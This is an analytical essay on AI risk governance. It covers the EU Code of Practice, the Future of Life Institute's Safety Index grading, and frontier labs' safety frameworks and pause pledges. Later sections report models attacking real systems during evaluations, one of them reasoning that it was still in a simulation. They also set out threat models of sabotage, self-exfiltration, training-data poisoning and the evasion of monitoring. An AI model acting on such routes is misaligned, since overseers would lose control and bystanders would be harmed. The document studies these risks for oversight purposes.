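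Each row of the table above is such a pair. Engineers can follow a rule like "at a score of 70%, stop 99 groups in 100", and auditors can check it. The original limit of one in 100,000 remains visible, so a critic can ask whether stopping 99 in 100 is enough. If a company publishes only the score and the safeguards, the critic can't tell whether it considered the danger small or accepted a large one.

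The hard part is justifying the link between the score and the risk. In late 2025 SaferAI used Murray and colleagues' method, described earlier, to estimate that link for nine kinds of cyberattack. The estimates are ranges, which suits the Code's request for probability distributions or other adequate formats. A company could use them to justify a threshold for cyberattacks.

For loss of control, nobody knows the equivalent of $a$, the number of serious attempts per year, because the "attempts" would come from the model itself. A company could still pair a capability with a safeguard, for example by requiring stronger monitoring once a model can disable ordinary logs. That precaution would be based on judgement, since no one could derive it from a tolerated probability.

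### Signatories and enforcement

By August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the major Chinese developers had joined. Meta was still subject to the Act, but it had not promised to define risk tiers or justify a safety margin.

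METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on the chapter to write an example framework that companies could adapt. It includes a section on how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. METR said the document did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

None of the main signatories' frameworks from 2025 appears to state a tolerated annual probability of a catastrophe. xAI came closest in August 2025, when it published "risk acceptance criteria" under which its model should lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test and answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects. These criteria set measurable limits on behaviour but don't measure the probability of harm. A model could meet both and still pose a large risk if the few answers it gave were the ones an attacker needed. Companies must give the AI Office their frameworks without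 redactions, so the office may have seen figures that the public hasn't.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information, evaluate models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

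These powers let the AI Office ask a company that calls a catastrophe "unlikely" what probability it had in mind and what evidence supports that figure. The Office could then discover that one company means one in a thousand and another means one in a million. The Commission can fine a company that gives misleading information. The Code also lets the Office ask for many more samples of a model's test results than the five per evaluation that companies must supply.

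It would then have to decide whether either figure was too high, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit. The AI Office could issue guidance on unacceptable levels of risk, as the December 2024 draft envisaged. Adding a limit to the Code would be slower, because companies would have to agree to the new version. The third draft says updates are "without prejudice to the need for Signatories to sign" them.

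## Safety guarantees in the AI Safety Index

FLI lacks the EU AI Office's power to ask companies how likely they think a catastrophe is, so it grades them publicly in its AI Safety Index. The index gives each company grades from A to F in six domains. One of them, existential safety, covers how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In the first edition, FLI reserved an A in that domain for "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophe. It has since softened the wording, but no company has scored above D+ for existential safety in any edition.

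### How FLI arrives at a grade

FLI's staff first choose the companies and the practices to compare, called *indicators*. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators, from bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) to a company's legal structure. For that edition, FLI chose nine companies, mainly by their rank on a public leaderboard of AI models, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

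The staff then compile evidence sheets from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They add answers from a company survey. In 2026 the survey had 35 questions, and five of the nine companies returned it. The sheets also cite the EU Code and state laws from California, New York and Illinois, but FLI tells reviewers to treat these as background, not as a scoring guide.

A panel of outside experts reads the sheets and gives each company a letter in each domain. FLI assigns reviewers the domains closest to their expertise and lets them decide how much each indicator counts. It converts the letters to numbers on the American scale, where A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for F. If $n_d$ reviewers grade domain $d$, and reviewer $r$ gives a grade worth $g_{d,r}$, the company's overall score is

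$$S=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{d,r}\right).$$

All six domains therefore count equally, however many indicators or reviewers each one has.

FLI says it uses outside reviewers to make the evaluation impartial and to bring in knowledge of both technical research and policy. For the first panel it preferred academics and nonprofit leaders, to minimise conflicts of interest. FLI doesn't mention another reason to use outsiders, which is that few people would trust grades from the staff of an organisation that lobbies for regulation of the same companies. It hopes the grades will encourage companies to behave more responsibly.

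The AI Safety Index has had four editions, starting with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and Anthropic came first in all of them.

| Edition | Companies | Reviewers | Anthropic's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 7 | C (2.13) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 6 | C+ (2.64) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 8 | C+ (2.67) |
| July 2026 | 9 | 7 | C+ (2.66) |

FLI's website still listed the July 2026 edition as the latest in late August.

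### What a company needs for an A

FLI gives reviewers a short description of each grade. The descriptions for existential safety changed a good deal between the first edition and the fourth:

| Grade | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI | Comprehensive strategy, based on evidence, with "quantitative safeguards" and research plans |
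| B | Strategy will very likely prevent such catastrophes | Strong strategy, with clear aims and technical methods likely to prevent catastrophe |
| C | Strategy will probably prevent them | Basic strategy, with limited technical or measurable safeguards |
| D | Strategy might reduce some large risks | Weak strategy, with vague or incomplete plans and little technical rigour |
| F | No strategy, or a useless one | No credible strategy; lacks safeguards or adds to catastrophic risk |

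The 2024 scale mostly measures whether the strategy would work. A reviewer who thought a company had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe could have given it a B, and only a guarantee would have earned an A. The 2026 scale puts more weight on how complete and rigorous the strategy is. Its top grade still mentions numbers, but a "quantitative safeguard" is easier to produce than a quantitative guarantee. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests is arguably such a safeguard, but as the example of persistent attackers showed, that figure doesn't put an upper limit on the risk of harm.

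In 2024 the four indicators in this domain were the company's strategy for control and alignment, the kind of AI it wanted to build, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. By December 2025 FLI had replaced the indicator on the kind of AI with one on internal monitoring. None of the indicators has "guarantee" in its name.

The detailed sheets of July 2026 come closer to what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) demands. Under "Existential Safety Strategy", FLI gave reviewers a table with a column headed "Quantitative Safety Plan", which it describes as quantitative bounds on the risk that control or alignment fails. That is nearly the definition of a quantitative safety guarantee. FLI's staff found no public plan of this kind at any of the nine companies.

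The written definition of the same indicator is less strict. Under it, a company should ideally have a research agenda that is "highly likely" to solve the main problems of alignment and control, and be able to show that it can detect misaligned systems and reliably prevent their escape. A reviewer could accept such a demonstration without seeing a number. The sheet therefore mixes the demonstrated and quantitative standards, and reviewers can choose how much weight to give the column of missing bounds.

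FLI also doesn't specify how low a bound would have to be. If a company published a well-justified estimate that its annual risk of losing control was at most 5%, it would be the first to fill the column, but its bound would be five million times the limit Russell has asked for. Reviewers would have to decide, without guidance from the scale, whether to reward the company for its honesty or fail it for the danger.

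Neither version of the scale mentions mathematical proof, whereas FLI's policy paper of February 2025 would require formal verification before anyone deployed AGI. The Index grades existing companies, so FLI may have seen little point in asking for something that none of them could supply. Because the two standards differ, a company could get an A in existential safety and still be unable to release AGI under FLI's proposed law.

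The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stressed commitments and plans more than guarantees in the summaries of the index's two 2025 editions. The *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) found a "striking lack of commitment" to many areas of safety, above all to preventing loss of control. In December, FLI told companies to produce concrete safeguards with clear triggers, and either to present a credible plan for controlling AGI or to say that they did not intend to build it. A company could satisfy that request by demonstrating safety.

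### What the reviewers asked for

Individual reviewers have been more demanding than the grading scales. When the first edition came out, Russell, who was on the panel, said that none of the companies' current activity provided any kind of "quantitative guarantee of safety". The report also describes an unnamed reviewer who wanted Anthropic to move towards "logical or quantitative guarantees". "Logical" presumably means proof, which the scale didn't require.

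Some companies had expressed similar hopes. According to the evidence the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers in 2024, Anthropic thought interpretability might one day let it check a model much as programmers review code, and perhaps "provide strong guarantees of safety". xAI planned to use formal verification to guarantee that code was correct, which was the most direct reference to proof in any company's entry. xAI still got an F for existential safety (a score of 0.35). This seems fair, because it had announced a research interest but had not published a strategy for controlling advanced AI.

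Russell repeated his demand in December 2025, this time with his figure of one in a hundred million. This was one reviewer's opinion, and the official recommendations in that edition were much less demanding. But FLI printed it prominently beside the results, where a reader could easily mistake it for the standard the panel had used.

The panel's advice about thresholds is more practical. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", much as it had the previous December, and gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta similar advice. A company could derive such thresholds with Koessler and colleagues' method, at least for cyberattacks.

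FLI places this advice mainly in a separate domain, safety frameworks. Anthropic received the highest grade there, a B-, although the panel thought its thresholds too qualitative. xAI had published numerical thresholds for a few risks but received a D. Reviewers pointed out that nobody at xAI had clear authority to make decisions under the framework and that no procedure linked a breach to a decision about release, so they considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They apparently gave accountability more weight than numbers, which is sensible because a threshold has little effect if nobody has to act when a model crosses it.

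The first edition also included likelihoods in another scale. To get an A in risk assessment, a company needed assessments that covered "likelihoods" and included external verification. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. One reviewer noted that standards for acceptable risk did not yet exist, and the EU Code also lacks them.

### Existential safety grades over time

The table below shows the grades for the domain. The December 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). For July 2025, The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) gives only the highest grade, a D.

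| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (1.57) | D or lower | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- (0.93) | D or lower | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D (1.10) | D or lower | D | D |
| Meta | F (0.17) | D or lower | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.35) | D or lower | F | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0) | D or lower | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D or lower | F | F |
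| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The text of the July 2026 report says no company exceeds C-, which suggests one reached it, but the highest grade on the scorecard is D+. The text also gives OpenAI a C+ overall, while the scorecard gives it a C. The C is correct, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

The D+ grades don't measure progress towards a guarantee. All nine companies had the same entry in the column for quantitative plans, so it can't explain any differences between their grades. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the top three scored higher because they had done more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. Its staff counted 46 safety papers from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta had nine, Alibaba Cloud four and the other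 companies none. The kinds of research FLI lists as examples don't include formal verification.

OpenAI got a higher grade than Google DeepMind with fewer papers, so the reviewers evidently considered more than the number of papers. OpenAI's plan to monitor its own coding agents may have helped. Under that plan, another model reviews the agents' actions and reasoning and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. Google DeepMind had a research agenda built around safety cases. One kind is an argument that a model is incapable of causing serious harm, and another is an argument that safeguards would catch the model if it tried. Both plans belong under demonstrated safety. The reviewers thought that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

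Newspapers gave this domain a lot of attention. Axios put it in a headline, *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025), and Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst grades possible. The bad grades are probably justified under either version of the scale, since a company that has published no strategy at all would fail even without a strict standard of proof.

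### From six domains to one score

The first edition printed decimal scores for every domain, so readers can check the arithmetic. Anthropic scored 2.67 for risk assessment, 2.83 for current harms, 1.67 for safety frameworks, 1.57 for existential safety, 2.42 for governance and 1.63 for transparency. Its overall score was

$$\frac{2.67+2.83+1.67+1.57+2.42+1.63}{6}=\frac{12.79}{6}\approx 2.13,$$

which is a C. A reader who had only the letters would get a different answer. The same six grades were C+, B-, D+, D+, C+ and D+, and converting them back to numbers gives

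$$\frac{2.3+2.7+1.3+1.3+2.3+1.3}{6}\approx 1.87,$$

which is a C-. The reason is that FLI's letters round down. A score of 1.67 is almost a C-, which starts at 1.7, but it appears as a D+. The July 2026 letters likewise give Anthropic an average of 2.55, while its published score is 2.66.

Rounding can also create apparent trends. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026, which the scorecard marks with a downward arrow, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. The panel changed between the two editions, and the later one added a company and two indicators, so a drop of 0.03 is not evidence that OpenAI's safety practices got worse.

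The overall grade is an average, so a company can make up for a failure in one domain with good grades in others. If a company earned an A in five domains and an F in existential safety, its score would be $20/6\approx3.33$, a B+. Under FLI's policy proposals, by contrast, a developer without an acceptable bound on the risk of its most powerful systems could not release them, however well it protected whistleblowers or marked its images. Readers can check whether a company meets FLI's demand in the existential safety sheet, but not from the overall grade.

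Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's July 2026 average would have been between 2.85 and 2.93, a B- instead of a C+. An A in that domain would have raised its overall score to a little over 3.0, a B. So a company that met the hardest request in the Index would gain less than half a grade point overall.

### How much can the grades tell?

Reviewer discretion has some advantages. A fixed formula might have rewarded xAI for its numerical thresholds, and companies could have learned to collect points without becoming safer. FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent, and says that panellists' backgrounds inevitably influence their judgements.

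The definition of an F leaves reviewers wide discretion. Under FLI's July 2026 scale, a company receives an F if it has no credible strategy and either lacks safeguards or increases exposure to catastrophic risk. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement" and risking an irreversible loss of control. Taken literally, that description would support an F for both, yet they received the highest grades in the domain. The reviewers probably, and reasonably, gave them credit for their research, but a different panel could have failed them on the same evidence.

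FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can see how far reviewers disagreed. In the first edition, at least four people graded each domain. Suppose four reviewers all give a company a D for existential safety. If one of them leaves and the replacement gives a C+, the average becomes

$$\frac{1.0+1.0+1.0+2.3}{4}=1.325,$$

and the company moves up to a D+ without having done anything. FLI could publish the range of grades for each domain without naming anyone, and readers would then know which changes to take seriously.

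Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur served on the panel in December 2024, December 2025 and July 2026, but other members, including Bengio, who was on the first panel, did not serve in all three. The number of indicators fell from 42 in the first edition to 35 in December 2025, then rose to 37. FLI kept the indicators largely stable between the last two editions so that readers could follow each company's progress. Comparisons between those editions are more reliable than comparisons with 2024, when a D in existential safety also had a different meaning.

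The index's largest weakness is probably its reliance on disclosure, and FLI says so. FLI cannot easily tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices secret. It also cannot verify companies' claims, so it assumes that official reports are true, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes". The index leaves out some important precautions, such as spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely publish the information. It may also undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture.

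FLI notes that Chinese developers may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with the authorities through other channels, and it gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them judge. Z.ai, which received an F, told FLI that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but had not published it, so reviewers could not assess its quality.

The same applies to numerical bounds, since FLI's search covered only "public-facing" plans. A European or American company might have given the AI Office a probability that it hasn't shown anyone else. But private disclosure is a weaker excuse for a guarantee than for other safety practices, because outsiders can't challenge the assumptions of a bound they haven't seen. A secret figure would therefore do little to justify public confidence.

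The July 2026 edition offers a rough check on the method. The panel ranked OpenAI ahead of its rivals in risk assessment, but noted that outside testing of its models finished only after they had been widely used inside the company, and advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the month before the Hugging Face attack. That attack began in an internal evaluation, so the panel's advice might not have prevented it. Still, the panel's written comments identified a weakness close to the one that mattered, while the scorecard alone showed OpenAI near the top.

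### An advocate as examiner

FLI campaigns for laws that would restrict the companies it grades, and bad grades help its case. It also chooses the indicators, writes the grade descriptions, gathers the evidence and summarises the results. FLI reported that Tegmark personally invited the first panel. Two of its seven members, Russell and Bengio, had written the guaranteed safe AI paper with him that year. Another member, Revanur, leads Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047. FLI says it selected reviewers without conflicts of interest, which seems to mean mainly that they don't depend on the companies. Several had already taken FLI's side in the policy debate.

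FLI's choice of standard affects the grades. An organisation that thought guarantees were impossible for now might have required only excellent testing and monitoring for an A, and the leading companies might then have received a B or a C for existential safety on the same evidence. This doesn't make FLI's grades wrong. The reviewers include respected researchers with reputations to protect, and the panel has given credit to companies that disagree with FLI on policy. FLI also publishes the evidence sheets, so sceptics can grade the companies themselves.

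The clearest problem is that some indicators measure cooperation with FLI. In the first edition, companies that didn't engage with the survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain. The two companies that answered it, xAI and Zhipu AI, had the best grades in that domain. In July 2026, two of the ten information-sharing indicators covered completing FLI's survey and endorsing its Superintelligence Statement of October 2025.

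Giving companies credit for answering the survey is defensible, because their answers give the public information it wouldn't otherwise have. That reason doesn't apply to endorsing the Statement, because a company could disclose everything about its models while opposing a ban on superintelligence. An endorsement is also weak evidence of safety, since it doesn't require the company to change anything it is doing now.

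The effect on grades is probably small. If reviewers gave the ten indicators equal weight, the Statement would account for one sixtieth of the overall score, or at most

$$\frac{4.0}{60}\approx 0.07$$

points. FLI doesn't fix the weights, so the real effect could be larger or zero. But OpenAI missed a C+ in July 2026 by 0.02. If it received no credit for this indicator, an endorsement could have been enough to restore its old grade, with no change in how it builds or tests its models.

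## How frontier developers responded

FLI's staff found no quantitative safety plan at any of the nine companies in the July 2026 Index, and the companies have told FLI little about why. Their direct replies are mostly about the Index itself. The companies say more in the frameworks and risk reports they publish for other readers, where they describe the evidence they are willing to offer and sometimes explain why it doesn't include a number.

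### Replies to FLI

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the 2026 survey. In 2024, only xAI and Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) did. The Future of Life Institute reported that xAI skipped the survey for the first time in 2026.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Tegmark said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and he took the increase in responses as a sign that the companies care. He may be right, but answering the survey requires much less of companies than FLI's policy papers propose. Sixteen of its 35 questions concern whistleblowing policies, which a company can describe without accepting any limit on risk.

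Mistral, which came last, made the clearest objection. It told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV. It explained to Axios that because it publishes its models' weights, business customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. It also argued that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on their power.

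Mistral has a point about scrutiny, since outsiders can't test a bound on the risk of a model they aren't allowed to examine. But its reply leaves safety to whoever downloads the model, which could include a terrorist. Openness doesn't fully explain Mistral's bad grade either, since Z.ai also publishes open models, and it answered the survey and came fifth.

Replies to the 2025 editions were vaguer. Google DeepMind told The Guardian in July 2025 that its safety work went well beyond what the Index captured, and in December OpenAI pointed to its safeguards and testing. Both statements could be true without either company being able to guarantee that its systems are safe.

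### What the frameworks offer instead

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The frameworks of the four leading American developers all rely on capability thresholds, and none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach, roughly specifies the severity part of a risk threshold but not the likelihood. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can measure a closely related capability, and then sorts models by whether they reach a "High" or "Critical" level of that capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are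 sufficient, but the company's leaders can overrule it. FLI's reviewers want OpenAI to remove that power.

OpenAI explains in a separate document how it complies with Californian and European law. The document extends OpenAI's risk assessments to some models used only inside the company, to cover the risk that they get around human oversight. After the Hugging Face attack, this looks like one of the more important provisions.

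Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before release. In the safety case, staff explain how they have reduced the risk to a manageable level, which the company doesn't define numerically.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave some of the reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They think AGI could arrive soon, so they concentrate on protections that engineers can quickly add to current training methods. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace neural networks with verified code would hardly qualify. Shah and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers must prepare for dangerous capabilities before they have clear evidence of them. The dilemma is a good argument for preparing early, but it also means there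 is little data from which to calculate a probability.

Under its February 2025 framework, Meta starts from specific catastrophes and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one. Meta addressed quantification more directly than the other developers did. It said the science of evaluation wasn't robust enough to provide definitive quantitative measures of a system's risk, so senior staff would make the judgement. It has since published a more detailed framework that covers loss of control, but FLI's panel still asked for thresholds that are "measurable and risk-tiered".

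Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer "make a strong argument" for safety once its models reach certain capabilities. For instance, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make known biological weapons, the developer should argue that small groups won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't specify how large an increase would be significant.

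A strong argument of this kind is close to a safety case. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will determine whether a model is too dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough. It admits that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Anthropic's position on who should judge is therefore fairly close to FLI's.

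An early version of Anthropic's policy tried a more quantitative approach. It mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models the company had tested and larger ones that might be dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Its online policy history includes its warning that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" in future (Anthropic, 2026).

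### What "low" means in a risk report

According to the same page, Anthropic's new risk reports "quantify risk", but they give their headline ratings in words. A pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly the same rating in February 2026.

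Anthropic based its assessment of Claude Opus 5's alignment risk partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026), published on 24 July, noted that the company had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had "no new concerning alignment properties". This is a sensible way to save work, but any mistake in the rating for Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

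Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The 186-page report behind the new rating covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It considers eight ways a catastrophe could happen, such as a model sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers or poisoning the training data of its successors.

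For these routes, Anthropic breaks the risk into parts. Its calculation has roughly this form:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{flaw exists})\times(\text{harm if nothing stops it})\times P(\text{safeguards fail}).$$

It does this for three kinds of misalignment and gives most of the terms a verbal rating:

| Kind of misalignment | Flaw exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
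| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, and limited to certain situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with flaw) | Low |

The known flaws are rated "high" in the first column because staff have already seen them. Anthropic considers them worrying but not catastrophic, and thinks they mostly come from models trying too hard to finish a task.

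For unknown flaws, the evidence is more indirect. Earlier models trained in similar ways haven't turned out to be severely misaligned. When researchers deliberately trained a model to behave badly in most situations, the bad behaviour was easy to notice. Anthropic also argues that current models aren't capable enough to complete all the steps a catastrophe would require. Much of this depends on the claim that the models probably can't secretly undermine the company's oversight. If they can't, and staff have seen no serious sabotage, that is good evidence that there isn't any.

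Anthropic's case for its safeguards is that a model that wanted to cause harm would probably try several times, some of the attempts would happen where the company monitors activity, and staff would notice at least one and stop the rest. This argument relies heavily on repeated attempts. If monitoring catches one attempt in five and the attempts are independent, a model that tries ten times has an 89% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 20% for a model that tries only once. Anthropic had acknowledged this weakness in the 2025 pilot, saying its evidence gave less reassurance about "one-off actions".

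Recent evidence also counts against the third link. Anthropic's models attacked real systems during evaluations that were supposed to be simulated, and the first incident, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The letter says the company began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package "would be a real-world attack if its environment were real", then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic may monitor evaluations differently from its own research, but a three-month delay makes it harder to assume that staff would notice sabotage in time.

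### What a number would add

If an undetected flaw of the kind in the table's second row would certainly lead to catastrophe, one reader might take "very low" to mean one in 10,000 and "somewhat low" to mean 10%, which gives a combined risk of one in 100,000. Another reader who accepts the same report might take them to mean one in 100 and 40%, which gives one in 250, a risk 400 times higher.

Numbers would also show how much depends on the central claim. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of such a flaw and a 20% chance that safeguards fail, so the combined risk is one in 5,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that models can evade oversight in secret after all, and that in this case the two figures rise to 10% and 80%. The total becomes

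$$0.95\times0.0002+0.05\times0.08\approx0.0042,$$

or about one in 240. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility that one assumption is false, as it did with the two diesel generators and the flood. (All of these figures are invented.) A reader of the verbal ratings can see that the assumption matters, but not that it could raise the total twentyfold.

To give a quantitative guarantee, Anthropic would have to fill in the table, define the catastrophe, state the period, justify an upper limit for each term, and allow for routes to catastrophe beyond the eight it considered. The last is probably the hardest, because the main argument that the list is complete is that staff tried hard to think of other routes. The resulting probability would very likely be far above Russell's limit of one in a hundred million. But Anthropic could publish ranges for the terms now, without claiming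 that they add up to a guarantee, and critics could then say which ranges are too low.

### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was closer to FLI's position on the burden of proof. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The executive summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It didn't define "acceptable" numerically, but the company was supposed to stop if it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough.

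Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the accompanying announcement, the first being that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

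Second, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but governments moved slowly and became more interested in competitiveness. Third, the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, according to which the highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

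All three rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It could have kept the promise and defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, and it deserves some credit for saying openly that it wouldn't.

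The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

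If two companies follow this policy and are level with each other, both may continue even if neither can make a strong argument for safety. The first rule doesn't apply because neither is ahead, and the second doesn't apply because the other company has no strong argument either. This is true even if each would gladly stop if the other did. A single careless competitor also stops the second rule from applying to everyone else. The policy therefore removes the duty to pause in a close race, which is where FLI most wants one.

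Anthropic has since softened the wording. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, adds that in other cases the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has strongly considered a pause.

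The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Its reviewers thought the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and they asked Anthropic to reverse its own. During the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to FLI, each statement was conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together under terms they could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end the pause.

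The developers' position is reasonable if a pause by one company would make the world less safe. It is weaker as a reply to FLI, which asks governments to impose the same rule on everyone. Anthropic agrees that government action is necessary, and a law that bound its competitors would remove its main reason for dropping the promise.

### Letting outsiders check

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and say so if it considers a risk high in absolute terms. Under Version 3.0, it can justify going ahead partly by comparing itself with less careful competitors. If it does, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy make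 the final decision.

The policy requires an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026 it has also required one whenever the trust asks for it. Anthropic has invited other reviews voluntarily, including one of its February report, which had rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as very low. METR (2026), which saw some unpublished material, concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this rating, and criticised its analytical rigour. METR didn't have to show that the risk was high to reach this conclusion. A regulator would work the same way if the developer had the burden of proof, but METR, unlike a regulator, had no power to stop anything.

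In September 2026 Anthropic went further and pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company. OpenAI said it would do the same. An evaluator with access to transcripts might have noticed the April incident before July. The value of the pledges will depend on what the evaluators can see, whether they can publish their findings without permission, and who has to act on those findings.

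OpenAI also turned to the training stage that September, with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. This change of timing matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. A safety case for training, though still a demonstration rather than a guarantee, would have had to explain why the agents couldn't leave the test environment, including through the package registry, and a reviewer could have challenged that explanation beforehand.

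### The figures that leaders give in interviews

The heads of AI companies give numerical risk estimates much more readily when they speak for themselves. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. Earlier that year Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. Neither figure appears as a risk estimate in their companies' formal frameworks.

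The contrast looks damning, but these figures and Anthropic's "low" don't measure the same thing. Amodei was talking about all future AI, from every company, and about bad outcomes of many kinds. The August report concerns specific routes to catastrophe from models that Anthropic already had. Suppose "low" meant a 1% risk in each six-month period. Over ten years the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

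$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%,$$

which is not far from the interview figures, even with only one company. So Amodei could honestly believe both. The trouble is that nobody can check this, because Anthropic hasn't said whether "low" means 1% or one in a million.

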